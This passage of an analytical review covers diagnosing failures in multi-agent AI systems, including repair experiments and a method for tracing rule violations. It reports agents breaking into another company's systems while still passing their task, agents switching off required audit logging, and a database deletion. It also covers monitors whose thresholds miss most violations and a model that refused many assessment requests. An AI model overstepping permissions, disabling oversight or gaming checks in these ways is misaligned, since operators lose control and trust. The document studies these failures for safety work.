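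5. Therefore, a team of agents is safe only if someone can reliably diagnose its failures.

### Larger teams and harder failures

Teams of agents are growing in research and in commercial products. The ScaleMAS experiments used up to 128 agents, and Pitre and colleagues point to Amazon Bedrock, a service in which a supervisor agent coordinates specialized ones. Ordinary companies may not be following, since Reid and colleagues found few that deliberately connect several agents. But a team can also form without anyone planning it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

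The evidence on whether larger teams are harder to diagnose is mixed. Automated methods do worse on long records, but references between messages can help an investigator follow an error through a large team. None of the studies described here gave teams of different sizes the same tasks and measured how often investigators found the cause of a failure.

Pitre and colleagues found that going from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce the number of failures but changed their type. Reasoning errors became less common, while groups more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Suppression is probably harder to trace, because an investigator can find a reasoning error in one message but has to follow several rounds to see a group abandon a correct answer.

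### Repairs to ChatDev and AG2

Failures that are never traced to a cause do not always recur. Automatic retries get past many interruptions, and Huang and colleagues restored most of the performance that one team of agents had lost by telling the agents to challenge one another and adding an inspector agent. Neither measure requires knowing which agent was at fault. A narrower claim for diagnosis is that it leads to better repairs than the same effort spent on general checking.

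Cemri and colleagues read failed ChatDev runs and changed the system in two ways. They tested each version on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, and on writing 32 small programs, such as a chess game and a body-mass calculator.

| Version of ChatDev | Small programs solved (%) | HumanEval problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewritten role instructions | 34.4 | 90.3 |
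| Repeated review until the chief technology officer agent approves | 40.6 | 91.5 |

The reported gains of 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points, both measured from the original version, correspond to 11 and 13 successful programs instead of 8. Even the larger gain could be due to chance. If the new version kept all eight original successes, only five outcomes changed. If each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all five would go in the same direction one time in sixteen. The gains on HumanEval were under two percentage points.

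The two changes also did more than their short descriptions suggest. The rewritten instructions addressed a fault seen in the traces by allowing only senior agents to end a discussion, but they also told the reviewing agents to look for unusual cases, so the 9.4 points can't all be credited to clearer authority. Cemri and colleagues describe the other change in their main text as a check of the high-level goal, and in their appendix as a new topology in which work loops back until the technology chief approves it. This loop gives the programmer more attempts as well as more checks, and an engineer might have added it without ever reading a trace.

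Their AG2 experiment was larger, with 200 mathematics problems and six repetitions. A new prompt raised accuracy from 84.75 to 89.75 per cent with GPT-4 and from 84.25 to 89.00 per cent with GPT-4o. Replacing the original pair of agents with a solver, a coder and a verifier helped GPT-4o about as much, but it raised GPT-4's accuracy by less than one point, which could have been chance. The benefit of a repair can therefore depend on the model.

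The new AG2 prompt asked for verification and told the agents to answer "None" if a problem lacked necessary data. The second instruction would address the aquarium problem, in which an agent invented the price of the fish. A diagnosis can suggest a specific repair like this, which a general instruction to be careful would miss. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the result does not show how much each contributed.

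### Feeding a diagnosis back to the agents

Zhang and colleagues tested whether automated diagnosis helps multi-agent systems. After a failed run, they gave AgenTracer-8B the trace without the correct answer, then added its written analysis to the system's input for the next attempt. Over three rounds, accuracy rose by 4.8 points for OWL, which handles general assistant tasks, and by 14.21 points for MaAS on mathematics problems.

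Zhang and colleagues compared AgenTracer with two older methods that used GPT-4.1 to criticize the failed run. One of them, CRITIC, lowered MaAS's accuracy on assistant tasks by 5.5 points by the third round. The study did not include a control group that retried without feedback, so some of AgenTracer's gain may come from the extra attempts. AgenTracer's analysis may also contain useful advice even when it names the wrong step, and the results do not separate those cases.

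Luan and colleagues come closer to isolating the value of a diagnosis. For each of 536 failed web tasks, they allowed up to three complete reruns under each of three methods: the agents started afresh, reviewed their own failed answer first, or received advice from a separate critic. The best method repaired 37 failures, or 6.9 per cent. The researchers then replayed the run up to a suspicious step, told the agents what had gone wrong there and let them continue. A single attempt of this kind repaired 108 failures, or 20.15 per cent.

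Extra checking is unlikely to explain this difference, because two of the weaker methods also included checking and had three attempts. But the critic was given only the failed output, so the targeted method had better information as well as a better starting point. The targeted method still left four-fifths of the failures unrepaired.

This kind of repair does not require agreement on a single root cause. Annotators looked for the earliest step at which someone could usefully act, and recorded a symptom such as a broken constraint or repeated work. Three annotators working independently all chose the same step in 74 per cent of runs, and at least two agreed in 96 per cent. The experts whom In and colleagues asked to mark every contributing step agreed far less often. The two groups answered different questions about different traces, but people may find it easier to agree on where to intervene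 than on what caused the failure.

### Whether the repair suits the agent

A diagnosing model can recommend a repair that would help itself but not the agent that needs it. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, measured this with single agents. They scored each repair by how much it raised the chance of success over the original action, as Canale and Soulis do. This score depends on which model carries out the rest of the task. In one simulated household task, going to the fridge at the start was the best repair for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, but it didn't help the larger Qwen2.5-14B, which would have succeeded without it.

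When Liao and Liang chose repairs by rerunning the small model itself, its chance of success was about 71 points higher than with randomly chosen repairs. Rerunning the larger model instead reduced that gain by 25 points. Using a retrained version of the small model to choose repairs for the earlier version reduced it by 55 to 60 points. On a customer-service benchmark the loss was only 3 points, but the choice of repair mattered little there.

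In a separate set of household failures, a language model that read the log and picked a repair did 53 points worse than the agent's own reruns. When the researchers told the model what was inside closed containers, which the log didn't show, it usually found a good action but often placed it at the wrong step, and it still did 19 points worse.

Liao and Liang did not test teams, but a team's later steps may run on several different models. Engineers should therefore test a repair on the team that will use it, and test it again after replacing a model, because even an accurate diagnosis of a past failure may lead to the wrong repair for the current agents.

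### From wrong answers to harmful conduct

The deleted Replit database and the attack on Hugging Face show that some failures cause serious harm, but it is less certain that methods developed on wrong answers can explain such failures. Most attribution benchmarks start from a run that failed a task with a known correct answer. In July, agents that had broken into another company's systems could still have submitted their calculated flags and passed, in which case a tool that examined only failed runs would not have examined theirs.

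Harm can also arise from messages that are all acceptable individually. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, studied agents that broke a rule after reading such messages. His method, Collective Dependence Analysis (CDA), measures how strongly the deciding agent favours the forbidden action over a permitted one, based on the probabilities that its model assigns to each. He calls this the support for the action, and removes messages to see how it changes:

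necessity = support with all messages − support without this message
sufficiency = support with this message alone − support with no messages

The two measures help to distinguish four patterns:

| Pattern | What supports the forbidden action | Smallest removal that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Single | Message A is enough | A |
| Joint | A and B are both needed | A or B |
| Redundant | Either A or B is enough | A and B |
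| Mixed | A is needed, with either B or C | A |

CDA tests combinations of up to eight suspect messages because a search for one decisive message would fail in the redundant case, where removing either message alone changes nothing. It chooses the smallest removal that works, then reruns the agent's decision to see the effect.

Chidichimo first planted messages in conversations about tasks such as backups and payments. In the 1,670 conversations where the messages clearly pushed the agent towards a violation, removing the ones CDA selected cut the violation rate from 93 to 6 per cent. Removing only the most necessary message cut the rate to 45 per cent. When any one of three messages was enough to cause a violation, removing one message still left 99 per cent of the violations, compared with 10 per cent after removing CDA's selection.

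The more realistic test let agents write their own messages before deploying software. A rule required them to keep audit logging on, but they turned it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. CDA could analyse 485 of these, and its removals cut violations from 98 to 9 per cent. Correct decisions about whether to deploy rose from 20 to 79 per cent, so the removals did not just stop the agents from working. About 61 per cent of the 485 violations were redundant. In a second task, approving requests, agents broke no rules in 1,800 decisions, so there were no violations to repair.

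These results support using one method for diagnosing task failures to diagnose harm as well. Changing the record and rerunning the decision works for a rule violation much as it does for a wrong answer. But the assumption that a single step decides the outcome fits the violations poorly, since most of them had several causes that were each sufficient.

CDA was better at stopping violations than at explaining them. On tasks not used to develop it, it stopped all but 8 per cent of violations. When two messages were jointly necessary for a violation, it identified both in 62 per cent of cases. When three were, it never identified the exact group, although there were only four such cases. Removing one necessary message is enough to stop the action, but an investigator needs to find all of them to explain how the violation arose.

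Removing messages can also spoil good decisions. In recorded games of *Among Us*, where players try to identify hidden impostors, CDA reduced votes against a particular innocent player from 89 to 39 per cent, but 63 per cent of the new votes still went against innocent players. The same method cut correct votes against an impostor from 92 to 54 per cent. CDA finds what supports a specified action, and a person or a separate program still has to decide whether that action is wrong.

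Frontier models were extremely good at finding planted messages. GPT-6 Astra named the exact group in 2,516 of 2,520 conversations, whereas the best models find the responsible step in only about half of the short Who&When logs. This is probably more because the evidence was planted than because harm is easier to diagnose, since inserted errors are also easier to find in attribution benchmarks. In the agents' own conversations, removing the messages Astra selected left 9 per cent of violations, the same as CDA, but Astra removed twice as many messages. It also restored correct deployment decisions more often, in 89 per cent of cases.

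The study's main tests used at most 50 messages, compared with about 63,000 on the July message board, and CDA's removals worked less well in longer conversations. No people checked the explanations. Chidichimo works for and partly owns Artificial Societies, which funded the work, so independent replication would be valuable.

### Fewer agents or better models

A developer can avoid some of these problems by using one agent. Kim and colleagues' results support this for step-by-step planning, but not for tasks that are easy to divide, such as financial analysis. Single agents also need diagnosis, since all the failures that Liao and Liang repaired came from single agents. Using fewer agents in a design also does not stop separately launched agents from finding one another.

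Another response is to wait for better models. Newer models make fewer ordinary mistakes and are much better at finding the step that caused a failure than those of 2025. Cemri and colleagues doubt that better models will be enough, but they call this a conjecture, and their traces come from old models.

The stronger reason not to wait is that more capable models don't necessarily behave better. GPT-5 solved more tasks than DeepSeek-V3 but recovered far less often when told to trust a faulty agent. The agents behind the July attack were also capable. Better models may therefore reduce wrong answers without reducing failures caused by bad instructions, misplaced incentives or excessive permissions.

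### Containment before diagnosis

Diagnosis comes too late for irreversible harm, such as a leak of private data. Limited permissions, isolation and human approval of irreversible actions can prevent such harm without anyone knowing which agent would have caused it. This objection defeats the conclusion as originally worded, because a team of agents that has no means of causing serious harm can be safe even if nobody understands its mistakes.

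But containment can fail, and repairing it requires a diagnosis. After the repository outage in early July, OpenAI fixed only part of the problem, and a fuller diagnosis might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

Some methods also try to give warnings in time to act. Pitre and colleagues trained a small model to predict errors in a debate one round before they began. It used patterns such as disagreement and changes of answer, without reading the messages. It correctly predicted whether agents would agree too early in 66 per cent of debates, compared with 56 per cent for never warning. For failure to recover after an agent answered "unknown", the figures were 89 and 69 per cent. These predictions could trigger an extra check, but those for early agreement are too unreliable to be the only protection.

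Chidichimo's alarm gave a warning immediately before 81 per cent of violations, and 99 per cent of its warnings were correct. It had an advantage over an outside monitor because it used the deciding model's own probabilities, which many customers of hosted models can't see. Someone also has to specify the forbidden action in advance.

A more defensible conclusion is that operators should contain a failure first and, if it was serious, diagnose it before restarting the system. They should restart only after an explanation has held up in a test or they have removed the system's ability to repeat the harm.

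### Counting failures instead of explaining them

An operator could also compare versions of a system and keep the one that fails least often, without explaining any individual failure. This works well for common failures. Chen and colleagues suggest using patterns in past failures to direct the search for a cause towards the components that fail most often in a given architecture. That should make routine diagnosis faster, though it could lead an investigator away from an unusual one.

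For rare harm, the operator would need an enormous number of runs. If a system causes harm once in 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing no harm in 30,000 runs is

0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An operator would need about 30,000 harmless runs to be 95 per cent confident that a new version caused harm less often than the old one.

A diagnosis can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to test a repair by identifying the conditions that led to the harm. Suppose engineers recreate those conditions and the unrepaired system causes harm in a quarter of its runs. If the repair had no effect, the chance of 15 harmless runs in a row would be about 1 per cent (0.75¹⁵). This tests one explanation rather than the overall safety of the system, so operators would still need statistics from normal use to notice other problems.

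Cemri and colleagues recommend comparing failure modes before and after a repair, because an overall success rate does not show which problems the repair removed or introduced. A version with fewer failures could be less safe if its failures did more damage.

### Mistaken confidence in a diagnosis

A model used to diagnose failures may miss the same errors as the agents it examines. Pitre and colleagues found that teams running on one model had more trouble recovering from errors than teams that mixed models, and suggest shared blind spots as a reason. The same problem could affect an investigation that uses the agents' own model as the analyst, as METR's partly did. Using a different model reduces this risk but does not remove it. Three frontier models judged 94 per cent of CDA's explanations at least partly plausible, but they could all find the same wrong explanation plausible.

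Pitre and colleagues warn that developers could use superficial monitoring to make an unreliable system appear trustworthy, and that people could treat automatic failure labels as definitive explanations. A false diagnosis can be worse than none, because engineers stop looking for the real cause and managers may give the agents more authority.

Chidichimo's results show how a monitor could mislead its users. He set the warning threshold for GPT-6 Astra on neutral conversations, then applied it to conversations in which agents were under pressure or had incentives to break the rule. Every warning Astra gave was correct, but it warned of only 1 per cent of the violations. A user who checked only the warnings would think the monitor was perfect. Astra ranked risky decisions much better than this suggests, so the main fault was the threshold. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 649 of 4,200 requests to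 assess a decision, and an operator who counted those refusals as safe results would also be misled.

One protection is to treat each attribution as a hypothesis and test it, as *DoVer* (2025) does. Another is to plant known violations in conditions similar to real use and measure how many the tool misses, counting refusals separately. Planted faults are easier to find, so the score would overstate the tool's ability, and a poor score would be reason enough not to rely on it.
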